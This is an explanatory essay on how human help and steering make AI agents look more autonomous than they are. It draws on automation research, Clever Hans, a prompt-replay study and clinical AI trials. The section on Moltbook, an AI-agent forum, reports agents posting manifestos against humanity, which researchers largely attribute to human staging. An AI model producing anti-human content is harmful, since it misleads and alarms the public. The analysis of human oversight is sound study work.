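# Human steering behind apparent AI autonomy

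## What it means to say a person or a machine did the work

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code, over many steps towards a goal. Companies and researchers often describe agents as autonomous, usually meaning that they worked without human help. But people do help, often in ways that the finished product doesn't show. They choose the task, word the request and decide which results to keep, and they may correct the agent while it works. Steering is anything a person does that changes what an AI system produces. Knowing how much steering contributed to a result helps in judging what the system could do without it. It also helps in judging oversight, which is people's ability to notice that a system is going wrong and to stop or redirect it in time. Before language models existed, psychologists and engineers argued over whether people or machines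 did the work in chemical plants and cockpits, and sociologists had the same argument about pocket calculators.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company uses an agent to move its billing records from an old database to a new one. The agent works for six hours and delivers a migration that passes every test. The log shows that an engineer wrote a page of instructions beforehand, including a list of tables to leave alone. In the second hour, she stopped the agent because it had begun to round off fractions of a cent. In the fifth, she pointed it to a backup it had overlooked. She had also thrown away two previous attempts that went wrong early on. Her manager sees the finished migration and mistakenly tells colleagues that the agent did it by itself, though it isn't obvious how far wrong he is.

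The engineer steered the work before the run by framing the task. Steering at this stage also includes designing the harness, the software around a model (its tools, memory, standing instructions and retry rules). During the run she made two interventions. An intervention is a countable act of steering, such as an interruption, a correction or a takeover. Finding and fixing errors while the work is under way is corrective labour. After the runs she made a selection, keeping the good result and discarding the bad ones.

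Interventions, instructions and selection leave different traces. The log records each intervention and its time. It also records the instructions, but not the experience that led the engineer to write them. Selection leaves nothing in the log of the surviving run, so anyone who wants to know about it has to find the logs of the failed runs. The term "unaided run" means that nobody intervenes between the first instruction and the final result, so it rules out only help during the run. If the engineer had not intervened in the third attempt, it would still have owed a good deal to her page of instructions and to the two failed attempts from which she learned what to write.

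### The pair as the unit of analysis

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who founded the field of cognitive systems engineering, began from the combination of person and machine. *Cognitive systems engineering* (Hollnagel and Woods, 1999), a reprint of their 1983 paper, contrasts their approach with older studies of man-machine systems, which dealt mainly with the physical and physiological side of the work, such as whether an operator can reach a lever. The field's name can mislead because, as Hollnagel explained in a blog post quoted in *engineering cognitive systems* (2017), it can mean either systems engineering with some psychology added or the engineering of cognitive systems made up of person and machine together. He and Woods meant the second, and they titled their 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems*. A joint cognitive system is a set of people and machines treated as a single unit that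 perceives, decides and acts, and that is judged by what it achieves.

One practical reason to treat the pair as the unit is that the company cares whether the billing records survive. Another reason is that what the person does depends on what the machine does, and vice versa, so their contributions can't be measured separately and added up. The engineer read the third attempt closely because she had seen two fail. With a more reliable agent she would have read less, and the pair might have let through about as many errors as before. In *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming*, Xu and Gao (2024) apply this idea to AI, arguing that the performance of the whole depends on how well the parts work together, not on either part alone. They offer a framework for designers but don't measure how large the effect is.

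The theory also holds that automating part of a job changes the rest of it. Designers often assume instead that a machine can take over a person's part and leave the rest as it was, an assumption that researchers in the field call the substitution myth. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), which Woods co-wrote, explains that automating a subtask redistributes the task and so creates new ways for people and machine to depend on each other. A household robot may do many things on its own, but its owner has to set its goals, watch its progress and control it, none of which was part of the chore when the owner did it by hand.

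Bradshaw and colleagues accept that the robot does the chore, but they deny that everything around the chore stays the same. They point out that automation was supposed to free people's time and require less knowledge, but it created new mental work, often at bad moments, and required different knowledge. They also cite what Woods and Hollnagel call the law of stretched systems, under which people use any improvement in their tools to work harder and faster, so the system is soon at full capacity again. If this holds for agents, better agents won't necessarily mean less steering, since people will hand over harder tasks. But nobody can use the law to work out how much steering a particular system needs.

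A task force advising the US Secretary of Defense on drones and other unmanned vehicles took the same view in the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It told the Pentagon to give up "levels of autonomy", scales that rank a machine somewhere between full human control and full independence. It reasoned that a mission involves many functions at once, and a person may handle some and a computer others. The division shifts as the mission goes on, so one vehicle can be at several levels simultaneously. The task force preferred to define autonomy as a capability that helps the larger human-machine system accomplish its mission. "All autonomous systems are joint human-machine cognitive systems", it wrote, and no system is fully autonomous, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers, sailors, airmen or Marines".

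The task force's view came from a practical complaint that the services had rushed unmanned vehicles into war, and that units then needed additional staff to work around what the vehicles couldn't do. But it also thought the services were underusing automated functions that already worked, such as automatic take-off and landing.

The Defense Science Board's statement is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. The task force cites Woods and Hollnagel, so its support isn't independent of them. Its claim that human operators supervise every autonomous system "at some level" is also hard to refute, because the same sentence refers to the limits that designers build into the software. If those limits count as supervision, then people supervise even a thermostat. The statement is a good reason to look for the people around a system, but it doesn't measure how much they do.

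### What automation leaves for people

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the work that automation leaves to people in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is about industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. She observed that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and want to remove him, but still leave him the tasks they can't think how to automate. Nobody planned these tasks as a job, and they can be an arbitrary collection with little support for the person doing them.

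The operator's work is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes both harder. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Skills fade without use, and researchers have since looked for this effect in clinicians who work with AI. An operator who has only watched for a long time is therefore something like a beginner when he takes over, just when a fault calls for more than ordinary skill. He also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive a quarter or half an hour early to get that feel before they took over.

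Watching is no easier, since experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making the operator keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called the operator's task "an impossible task" for a deeper reason. If a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for certain decisions, the operator has no good standard for checking them.

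The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of how much they mattered. The engineer with the billing records stepped in twice in six hours, and either intervention may have decided the outcome. She presumably spotted the rounding error because she had written such code herself. Bainbridge reported a worry that the plants of her day relied on former manual operators to monitor them, and that later generations would lack those operators' skills. She also thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anybody, might need the greatest investment in training the people who stand by.

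Much of Bainbridge's paper is argument, supported by studies of industrial work from the 1970s and early 1980s. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited it with case studies from three domains. Technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained and there were new ones. For example, cheap cloud computing can make systems less dependable when developers use it to bypass company procedures. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point to the whole profession. Engineers tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of their procedures and automatic systems would work if people didn't adapt. None of this determines how much work is left to people. In 1983 it was whatever designers couldn't automate, and Bainbridge gives no reason why it should stay as large as it was.

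### Repair, and who gets the credit

Bainbridge's operator knows when he has taken over, but Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff University, is interested in help that people give without noticing. For example, if someone divides 1 by 3 on a basic eight-digit calculator and multiplies the answer by 3, it shows 0.9999999. Most people read this as 1 and would say that the calculator got the sum right. Collins calls this "repair", meaning that people make up for a machine's shortcomings, often without realizing it, and then credit the machine.

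In *Artificial Experts*, Collins (1990) argued that machines are limited because nobody can put everything a community knows into symbols, but that people still give machines abilities by the way they embed them in society. In the abstract of a 2013 talk, published on the software-testing site DevelopSense, he compared computers to medical prostheses. A replacement heart doesn't do exactly the same job as the original, so the surrounding body compensates. When a computer takes over a person's role, the people around it also have to compensate. Testing software therefore means judging whether those people will happily do the repairing, as well as checking that the program runs correctly.

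This is one way the manager could have reached his belief without anybody deceiving him. The engineer may well have done more than the interventions the log lists. Perhaps she read a clumsy table name as the one she had meant, or skipped a nonsensical paragraph in the agent's summary, and she might not remember doing so.

Repairing an AI's mistakes takes someone with the right knowledge. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, asked ChatGPT who he was and got a convincing answer that listed six books. One had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, one apparently didn't exist, and two were altered titles of books by other people. Collins could tell at a glance, but a reader who didn't know his work would have had no reason to doubt the list. The example is from around 2023 and doesn't show how often current models invent things, but it shows how much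 the apparent quality of an answer can depend on the reader.

In the same paper Collins revised part of his case. The AI he had criticised in the 1990s followed rules that programmers had extracted from people. He wrote that language models go through something much closer to human socialisation, because they take in human language on a large scale. In his view they lack the early upbringing that gives a person moral understanding. People instead intervene afterwards to bring the models into line with accepted ethics, which is also steering before the run, by people the user never meets.

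### Whether dependence shows a lack of ability

A surgeon is able to operate even if a nurse hands her the instruments and another doctor made the diagnosis. New employees get instructions, colleagues catch their mistakes, and editors reject their drafts. If needing such help showed a lack of ability, no human would have any. So human help alone doesn't show that a machine is incapable.

Some of the best support for this objection comes from the writers it is aimed at. Bradshaw and colleagues note that a Navy SEAL, whom most people would call highly autonomous, depends on his team for things no individual could do, and that the team depends on the rest of the Navy. The Defense Science Board's remark about soldiers also supports the objection, because if no soldier is fully autonomous, a lack of full autonomy doesn't separate machines from people. Collins holds that human intelligence belongs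 to societies and not to individuals. In summarising his idea, DevelopSense notes that even repair is something people do for one another all the time.

Collins, Clark and Shrager (2008), in *Keeping the collectivity in mind?*, disagree about what follows from an asymmetry between Collins and his computer. Collins pointed out that he could adapt to the computer but it could not adapt to him, and that he had to repair whatever went wrong between them. The philosopher Andy Clark, who thinks that tools can become part of a person's mind, accepted this but denied that it settled the matter. He borrowed an example from the philosopher David Chalmers. A person with a damaged visual cortex would still be the same person, so that relation is also asymmetric, yet the visual cortex does some of the mental work for as long as it functions. Similarly, people whose memory starts to fail find ways to compensate,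 and nobody concludes that their memory had been doing nothing before.

Clark seems right that a machine that needs repair can do a real share of the thinking. Whether the machine would accomplish anything without the person is a separate question, which Clark wasn't addressing. A visual cortex also does a share of the thinking, though it doesn't do much on its own.

People also sometimes help a machine that could have managed alone. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's capability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A sizeable team of NASA engineers managed the early Mars rovers in detail because a failure would have been so expensive, and NASA never made full use of the rovers' ability to act alone. Anyone who judged the rovers by how often people intervened would have underrated them. People can grant a system less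 autonomy than it can handle, or more, which is how over-trust leads to accidents.

A machine may also stop needing the help it needs now. Collins recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted no computer would ever beat a chess grandmaster, because he thought grandmasters grasp the board as a whole in a way no program could copy. Computers won without copying it, by calculating a little further ahead than anyone had thought would be enough.

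So the fact that people helped doesn't show that the machine is weak. Nor can the manager conclude from a good result that the machine is strong. An employer who has supervised many junior programmers knows roughly how much help is normal and allows for it when she judges a new one. She has no such experience with a new agent, and part of the help is invisible to her. The log records how much the engineer steered, but not whether the steering was necessary. To find that out, the employer would need to see the same task done with and without the engineer. Formal methods of dividing credit start from this kind of comparison.

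### How repair and selection change a success rate

An invented example gives an idea of how far wrong the manager could be. Suppose a task has 20 steps, an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. Without help, the agent succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

Now suppose a person works alongside the agent and fixes four of every five errors. The share of steps with an uncorrected error falls from 5% to 1%, so the pair succeeds with a probability of 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%. An observer who sees only the results and knows there are 20 steps would infer that the agent makes errors on 1% of steps, when it actually makes them on 5%.

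The person hardly seems busy in all this. She makes about 0.8 corrections per run on average. Yet out of 100 runs, around 36 succeed without any correction, 46 succeed because she fixed at least one error, and 18 fail. Her effect also grows with the length of the task:

| Steps in the task | Agent alone succeeds | With four errors in five repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

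Researchers often rate an agent by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. Measured in steps instead of hours, this agent's 50% horizon is about 13 steps alone and about 68 with the person.

The model is crude, and it overstates the person's contribution because real agents correct some of their own mistakes a few steps later. When the agent would have recovered anyway, her correction only saved time, and the agent's unaided success rate is therefore higher than 36%. She may also interrupt work that was going well.

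Selecting which attempt to show can mislead an audience as badly as intervening in one. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and somebody runs it ten times and shows the best result. The chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the result shown is a success about 65% of the time. An audience that takes it for a typical attempt overrates the agent's success rate by a factor of about 6.5.

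Running an agent ten times helps only if a person or a program can recognise a good attempt. If the task is code that must pass a set of tests, a program in the harness can pick the attempt that passes, and it is fair to say that the agent and harness together succeed 65% of the time, at ten times the cost. If the task is a business plan, whoever picks the best of ten contributes judgement that the agent may not have. The attempts also have to fail for different reasons, because an agent that misreads the request in the same way every time won't do better with more tries.

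The engineer with the billing records used both repair and selection. If her agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, as in the example with 20 steps, her corrections raise its chance of success from 36% to 82% per attempt. With three attempts, she has a more than 99% chance of getting a working migration to show. Her manager would see an agent that almost never fails, although without her it would fail on nearly two attempts in three.

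## Three studies that separate human cues from machine ability: Clever Hans, image prompts and Moltbook

An investigator can separate a machine's ability from human help by removing the help, holding it fixed while changing the machine, or looking for traces of it afterwards. In 1904, psychologists in Berlin removed the human cues that a horse called Clever Hans had been using to answer arithmetic questions. In 2023, researchers held people's prompts fixed and changed the image generator. Nobody could run a controlled experiment on Moltbook, a social network of AI agents that appeared in early 2026, so a researcher in Beijing looked for traces of human involvement in the timing of its posts.

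### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, an elderly man, exhibited his horse Hans for free around noon each day in a courtyard in north Berlin. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. Asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10, for 9/10. He also seemed to read German, know the calendar and pick out the note that spoiled a chord. Several naturalists said they were convinced. Most sceptics suspected that von Osten was signalling deliberately, with his hat, his long coat or the hand he put into a pocket full of carrots. But the president of an international association of performers, who knew the usual tricks, joined the believers after watching Hans.

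In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reasons that if the horse could think, it should make no difference whether the questioner knew the answer. Pfungst therefore posed each kind of problem in two ways, once with a questioner who knew the answer and once when nobody present did. For reading, he showed Hans number cards that no person could see. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum.

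| Problem | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst alternated the two conditions because Hans had a reputation for moodiness, and his admirers could explain away a single failure. A bad mood couldn't explain why Hans got every second question right. Everyone nearby also had to be unaware of the answer. Hans named the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates that nobody was supposed to know, but his keeper was present and knew those four. With more remote dates, "both man and beast were hopelessly lost".

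Pfungst next tested how the answer reached the horse. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly couldn't. Retellings sometimes mix up the two experiments. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, for example, gives 6% as the success rate when von Osten didn't know the answer. Hans tried so hard to see the questioner that Pfungst kept a separate category for trials in which he couldn't tell whether the horse had succeeded. In an earlier series with smaller blinders, 39 of 108 trials were doubtful, and Hans got 72% of those right. If Pfungst had counted them as unseen, Hans would have appeared to answer about 53% of questions correctly without seeing anyone.

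Hans responded to movements of the questioner's head. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Two observers with stopwatches, one watching the man and one the horse, tried to confirm this order of events. The results were inconsistent for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest, and in two early series the horse more often seemed to move first. The better evidence is that Pfungst could produce answers at will. When he only lowered his head, Hans tapped in 29 of 30 trials. When he told the horse to tap 13 but stayed bent over until 20, Hans tapped 20.

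The questioners were honest but signalled to Hans without knowing it, as Pfungst himself had done for some time before he discovered the signal. He noticed that he grew tense as the count approached the number he expected, and that when it arrived he relaxed and his head moved. When he asked how many angles a hexagon has, Hans tapped 6, then 2, then 27, depending on the number Pfungst had in mind. If he concentrated too hard, he relaxed early and Hans stopped short, and if he concentrated too little, Hans overshot. Questioners noticed the effort of thinking about the answer but not the movement, and even close observers missed it unless they knew what to look for. Visitors also did some repair, in Collins's sense, by attributing wrong answers to stubbornness or to a joke at the questioner's expense.

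Hans's actual skill was reading movements that trained observers had trouble seeing. Some of his apparent learning was really that of Pfungst, the psychologist testing him. In the first half of their trials, Hans tapped the number 1 correctly 49% of the time and the number 7 correctly 53% of the time. In the second half, he reached 92% and 96%. Pfungst credited the improvement "to the experimenter", meaning himself, because he had been clumsy at first.

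### The same prompts on two image generators

People also learn to use an AI model and change how they write prompts when a new one comes out, so better results with the new model may be partly due to better prompts. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much prompts contributed, using OpenAI's image generators DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. Both models are long out of date, so the figures are only of historical interest, but the method would work with any pair of models.

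In December 2023 the researchers recruited people online and analysed the work of 1,893 of them. Each participant saw a target picture and had up to 25 minutes to reproduce it by writing at least ten prompts. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth. The researchers assigned each participant a model at random and didn't tell them which one it was. They scored the images with CLIP, a neural network that turns pictures into lists of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the target's list and the generated image's list, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Because the same prompt produces a different picture each time, they generated ten images per prompt and averaged the scores.

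People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people with DALL-E 2, which is about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To separate the two changes, Jahani and colleagues replayed the saved prompts:

1. They ran the prompts of the DALL-E 2 group on DALL-E 2, which gave a baseline.
2. They ran those same prompts on DALL-E 3. The words hadn't changed, so the gain of 0.0084 came from the model.
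3. They ran the prompts of the DALL-E 3 group on DALL-E 3. The model was now the same as in step 2, so the further gain of 0.0079 came from the prompts.

By this estimate, the better model accounts for 51% of the improvement and better prompting for nearly all the rest. The evidence for the model's share is stronger because step 2 compares the same prompts on both models, while step 3 compares different people and relies on random assignment to make the groups similar. If prompting made no difference, a difference at least as large as the one in step 3 would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

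The even split also depends on changing the model first. The researchers ran the remaining combination too, giving DALL-E 2 the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 3:

| Who wrote the prompts | Gain on DALL-E 2 | Gain on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 group | 0 (baseline) | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 group | 0.0020 (not distinguishable from zero) | 0.0164 |

If the prompts were changed first and the model second, prompting would account for 0.0020 of the 0.0164 improvement, or about 12%, and the model for 88%. Treating either order as the correct one would be arbitrary. Longer prompts help only if the model can follow them, so most of the gain in step 3 is a joint product of model and user. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing joint products, averages over the possible orders and would give prompting about 30%. All these percentages are shares of the improvement between two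 models, and even the baseline images needed a person to describe the target.

A third group used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt before the image model received it. This reduced the benefit of the newer model by 58%. GPT-4 often added details or shifted the meaning, which may make a picture more attractive but doesn't help to copy one. So in 2023 an automatic prompter did worse than ordinary people with a few minutes' practice. This is weak evidence about whether a current model would still need human prompters if it had the target image and could look at its own attempts.

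### Skill with AI as a separate ability

Replay measures how well a group's prompts work, but it doesn't measure each user's skill. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) estimated individual skill from data on 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each person's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, so people aren't marked down for getting harder questions. The study estimated two abilities for each user, one for working alone and one for working with AI.

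Access to GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and access to Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23. That six-point difference is far smaller than the gap between the two models when tested alone. Riedl and Weidmann found that less able people gained the most from AI, though able people still did best overall. People who were better at inferring what others know and think did better with AI, but no better on their own. The quality of the AI's replies also varied with a user's perspective-taking from moment to moment, which suggests that the benefit comes partly from what people do in the conversation and not just from a fixed trait. These correlations don't show that training people in perspective-taking would help, and both models are now old.

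*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues, from a rereading of the study, that a readiness to copy the AI's answer doesn't explain users' "skill with AI". Copying should help with problems that the AI can solve alone and not with those it can't, but users who gained more on one kind of problem also tended to gain more on the other, with a correlation of 0.80. The data also fit a model with two abilities per person clearly better than a model with one.

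### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum where people could read but only AI agents could post. Within days, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, writing manifestos against humanity and inventing a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Li (2026) argues in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people were behind most of what went viral.

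The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media reported that anyone could post as any agent through an exposed database. A post might therefore come from an agent running on its own schedule, an agent whose owner had just told it what to write, or a person with no agent involved.

Li tried to tell these apart by the timing of posts. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at regular intervals, which Moltbook's instructions set at four hours or more. An owner can tell an agent to post at any time, which should make the gaps between posts less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of 1,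 1, 1 and 13 hours, which also average four hours, scores 1.5.

Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. The other 46,094 accounts, 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify.

Li then looked for the first post on each of six viral themes. Consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency began with irregular accounts. The first anti-human post came from an account in the middle range, but Li also attributed that theme to people because it became seven times rarer after an outage. Talk of "my human" followed a suggestion in Moltbook's instructions, and Li left the secret-language theme unresolved. No theme began with a clearly regular account.

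That is weak evidence. Li could classify only four of the six first posters by their timing, and four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time, since only 15.3% of accounts were in the autonomous group. The search terms were also broad. Any post with the word "existence" counted as being about consciousness, so the first match may not be the post that people shared. Some of the best evidence of staging came from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. He traced several viral screenshots and found that they led back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

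#### The outage as a test

Li's main check on the method was the outage. Moltbook went offline on 31 January because of the security breach and returned on 3 February. It had reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first. But elsewhere in the paper, Li gives the overall share as 54.8% and says the self-running agents resumed first. Li also describes the outage as 44 hours long, although the start and end times given are about 68 hours apart. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks and warns that errors may remain.

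The outage may also have produced part of the result. Li describes removing only gaps of under a second from the calculation. If the outage was left in, an agent that posted exactly every four hours for the whole fortnight, except while the site was down, would count as human-influenced. It would score just above 1 if the site was down for 44 hours and about 1.6 if it was down for 68. Many of the accounts that returned in the first six hours would also count as human-influenced, whoever ran them. In two four-day windows after the restart, the autonomous share was 47.9% and 39.3%, compared with 15.3% for the full period. This is consistent with the outage having lowered the full-period share, although accounts also tend to look more regular over shorter periods.

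#### What timing can show

Even without an outage, a self-running agent can post irregularly. It may wake every four hours but sometimes decide that it has nothing to post. If it posts at random on a share *p* of its wakings, its coefficient of variation is √(1−*p*), so it has to post on more than three-quarters of them to count as autonomous. *Autoreflection* (2026), which replies to Li directly, lists other causes that don't involve human steering, such as an agent responding to a mention or an owner shutting a laptop. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on a schedule, and some sessions left no visible post because the agent had failed Moltbook's verification puzzle or hit a posting limit.

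Even obviously automated accounts can act at irregular intervals. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of its data and found irregular timing in 99 of them. Yet most acted every few minutes or faster, and one had 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could manage. This analysis included comments, which Li left out, so it doesn't directly test Li's figures. The share of agents flagged as possibly human-controlled also depends on the test. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applied two tests to the same sample of roughly 10,700 agents. One looked for signs of a human daily routine, such as long breaks and little activity at night, and flagged 8.8%. The other used the coefficient of variation and flagged 20.1%.

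Regular posting around the clock for a week is good evidence that software was posting, but it doesn't rule out human steering. Four accounts produced about a third of the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all on one day, and when they commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Li attributes the accounts to a single operator running a script. Owners of ordinary agents also steer them before the run. As *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out, owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, tone and topics, and an agent can follow those files on a regular schedule.

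Readers may be unable to tell whether an agent's owner told it to write a particular post. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) argues that they can't, because the owner could always have privately told the agent to write the same words at the same time. Timing can still reveal differences between large groups of accounts.

None of this makes Moltbook entirely a hoax. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, Giordano De Marzo, Andres Marin and David Garcia (2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. People can hardly have typed that many comments, so software must have written most of them. They also found many of the patterns of human forums, such as a small share of posts drawing most of the attention and interest fading with time. But those patterns would look much the same whether or not a person had started the famous threads.

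### Using the methods on an agent at work

The company with the billing records could blind the test by replacing the engineer with someone who can answer the agent's questions but doesn't know what a correct migration looks like. It would need to have a trusted answer to score the result against and keep that answer from everyone involved in the run.

Replaying a long run would require the engineer's saved instructions and access to both the old and new agents. Her page of instructions would transfer easily, but her corrections might not, because telling an agent to stop rounding off fractions of a cent is no use if the new agent never rounded them. A long run is therefore harder to replay than a single image prompt.

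If the company can't repeat the work, it has to rely on behavioural traces. Its logs are better than Moltbook's public timestamps because they record interventions directly. It could also test any statistical method on runs where it knows whether somebody stepped in. Li couldn't do this check because there were no labelled posts to test against.

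## Nurses and endoscopists with AI, and after it is taken away

In hospitals, many clinicians can judge the same patients with and without AI, a comparison that the company with the billing records would find hard to arrange. Researchers at Ohio State University made this comparison with nurses to see how well nurses and software performed together. Researchers in Poland and Norway studied how well endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, performed without AI after they had worked with it. Both kinds of study bear on oversight, because people who are meant to catch a system's errors have to recognise them while looking at its answer and keep that skill after using the system for a long time.

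### Joint activity testing

The Ohio State group, which includes David Woods, a co-founder of cognitive systems engineering, tests the person and the software as a pair instead of testing the software alone. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024) traces this approach to a 1985 paper by Woods and contrasts it with two other schools, one that treats AI as a tool and one that treats it as a teammate. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) defines joint activity as more than one party, human or machine, contributing to a task. Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes their method, which measures how the pair performs as the challenge to it increases.

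The results go into a joint performance graph, which takes roughly three steps to build:

1. The researchers choose cases that range from easy to hard, including some in which the AI does well and some in which it does badly.
2. People work through the cases with and without the AI, and the researchers score their answers.
3. The researchers plot the scores against the difficulty of the cases, with a separate line for each way of working.

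A steep drop in a line indicates what Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls brittleness, a collapse in performance when conditions get difficult. Two systems can have the same average score even if one declines gradually and the other collapses. The group also hopes to use the graph to predict how a pair would cope with untested situations. This is riskier because the trend may not continue beyond the hardest case tested.

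### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and Woods published a large test of this kind in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, while most of the group's earlier projects had 20 to 30 people. Each participant reviewed vital signs and laboratory results for ten historical patient cases on a screen and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they rated their concern high for patients heading for an emergency and low for the others.

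Participants worked under four conditions: no AI help, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, annotations that highlighted relevant data in the chart, and both the prediction and the annotations. The annotations were meant as an explanation, so that a nurse could check whether the data supported the prediction.

The three researchers report the results in the AI Frontiers essay *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect.

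A fall of more than 100% is possible because the percentages measure the change in concern relative to the gap between participants' average ratings of emergencies and non-emergencies without AI. If that gap were 3 points, a misleading prediction that lowered concern for an emergency patient by 3 points would count as 100% worse, because a typical emergency would then get the same rating as a typical non-emergency.

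An average would hide the harm from bad predictions. Suppose, for simplicity, that every prediction is either very good or very bad, and take the middle of each range, a 60% gain and a 108% loss. If one prediction in ten is bad, the average is still a 43% improvement, and it stays positive until about 36% of predictions are bad. Better software makes the problem harder to see. With one bad prediction in a hundred, the average improvement is 58%, and a hospital couldn't tell from that figure that for some patients the software roughly cancels the nurse's judgement.

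#### Whether the nurses caught the errors

Without help, participants in this study easily judged some patients that the algorithm struggled with. When they were shown a misleading prediction for those patients, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Hospitals often hope that a clinician will catch the software's mistakes, and this study looked like a favourable case because neither the participants nor the algorithm was better on every patient, so each might have made up for the other's errors.

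Further analyses by Morey, Rayo and Woods suggest that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and that the prediction changed how they thought about the patient. The researchers don't blame laziness or a deliberate decision to leave the judgement to the software. The display showed the prediction as a solid red bar, which, Rayo told Ohio State University, "swept everything else away". The nurse was taking a cue from the software, where Clever Hans had taken his from a person, but the final rating still looked like the nurse's own.

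In the 20-step example, a person fixed four of every five errors. A hospital might try to estimate that share for its own staff by checking how often nurses judge such patients correctly without AI. The estimate would be too high, because nurses who can judge a patient correctly on their own may fail to do so when the screen shows a wrong answer.

The size of the effect is less certain than the number of participants suggests, because they judged only ten patients. The worst predictions can have involved only a few of those patients, and a different set might have produced a larger or smaller effect. The study deliberately included both good and bad predictions, so it doesn't show how often such software misleads nurses on a real ward. It also had only twelve licensed nurses, so it provides little evidence about experienced staff, although the analysis accounted for differences in clinical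 experience. Participants also couldn't go and look at the patient, as a nurse on a ward can.

Morey, Rayo and Woods also developed the method and are creating software to make it easier to use, so they have some interest in a result that encourages its use. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) reports two minimum requirements from the study, that evaluators should test people and AI together and that they should include cases in which the AI does badly. Both still seem sensible even if the true effect is half as large. A test using only typical cases would mostly have recorded the gains.

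### How often a pair beats the better of the two

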